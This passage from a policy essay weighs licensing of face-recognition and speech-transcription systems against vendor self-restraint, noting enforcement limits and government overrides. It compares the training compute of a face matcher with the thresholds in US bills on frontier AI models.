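Licensing could follow the distinction between verification and identification. An operator could need a licence to search a gallery of more than 10,000 people, and have to state whose faces the gallery held, where the faces came from and who could add to them. This would cover a crowd-scanning system but not phone locks, captions or Seeing AI. For speech, an operator could need a licence to transcribe more than a set number of hours of calls without the speakers' agreement. Canada already licenses work with pathogens in a similar way.

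A regulator with these powers could inspect the gallery, which Microsoft would not do. It could bind every vendor, so a customer could not avoid the rules by switching cloud companies. It would also have to give reasons that the customer could challenge in court. However, its power would end at the border, whereas Microsoft could cut off services to a foreign army in a day. When the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, the company replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

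Licensing has a larger weakness when the operator is the government. A federal licensing office in February 2026 would have been part of the administration that was demanding to use Claude for all lawful purposes, so it would have been unlikely to refuse the Pentagon. Governments can also override a vendor's refusal, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act. A licence would therefore protect people from companies and local police more reliably than from national security agencies, unless courts or an independent body issued it.

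In September 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses such as face recognition. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, instead covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

A face matcher is nowhere near that threshold. A large ArcFace network takes about 24 billion operations to process one face. Training on 5.8 million images, with 20 passes through the data and about three times the work for each image, comes to

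5.8 million × 20 × 24 billion × 3 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which is about 12 million times below the line. Speech models take more, but those small enough for a phone are also far below it.

Three newer proposals in Congress also concern frontier models, the most capable ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published in December 2026. They are the FRONTIER Act, a draft SAFE AI Act, and the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model is released. None is law. They might cover a large vision-language model that can pick out a person from a typed description, though perhaps only by testing it for other dangers. They would almost certainly not cover a face matcher of a few megabytes.

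Bills that regulate particular uses would cover small models more easily. The Traveler Privacy Protection Act, which senators reintroduced in 2025, would let air passengers decline face scans at security checkpoints and would restrict what the government does with the images. Its conditions would apply to any software used at the checkpoints, including free downloads.
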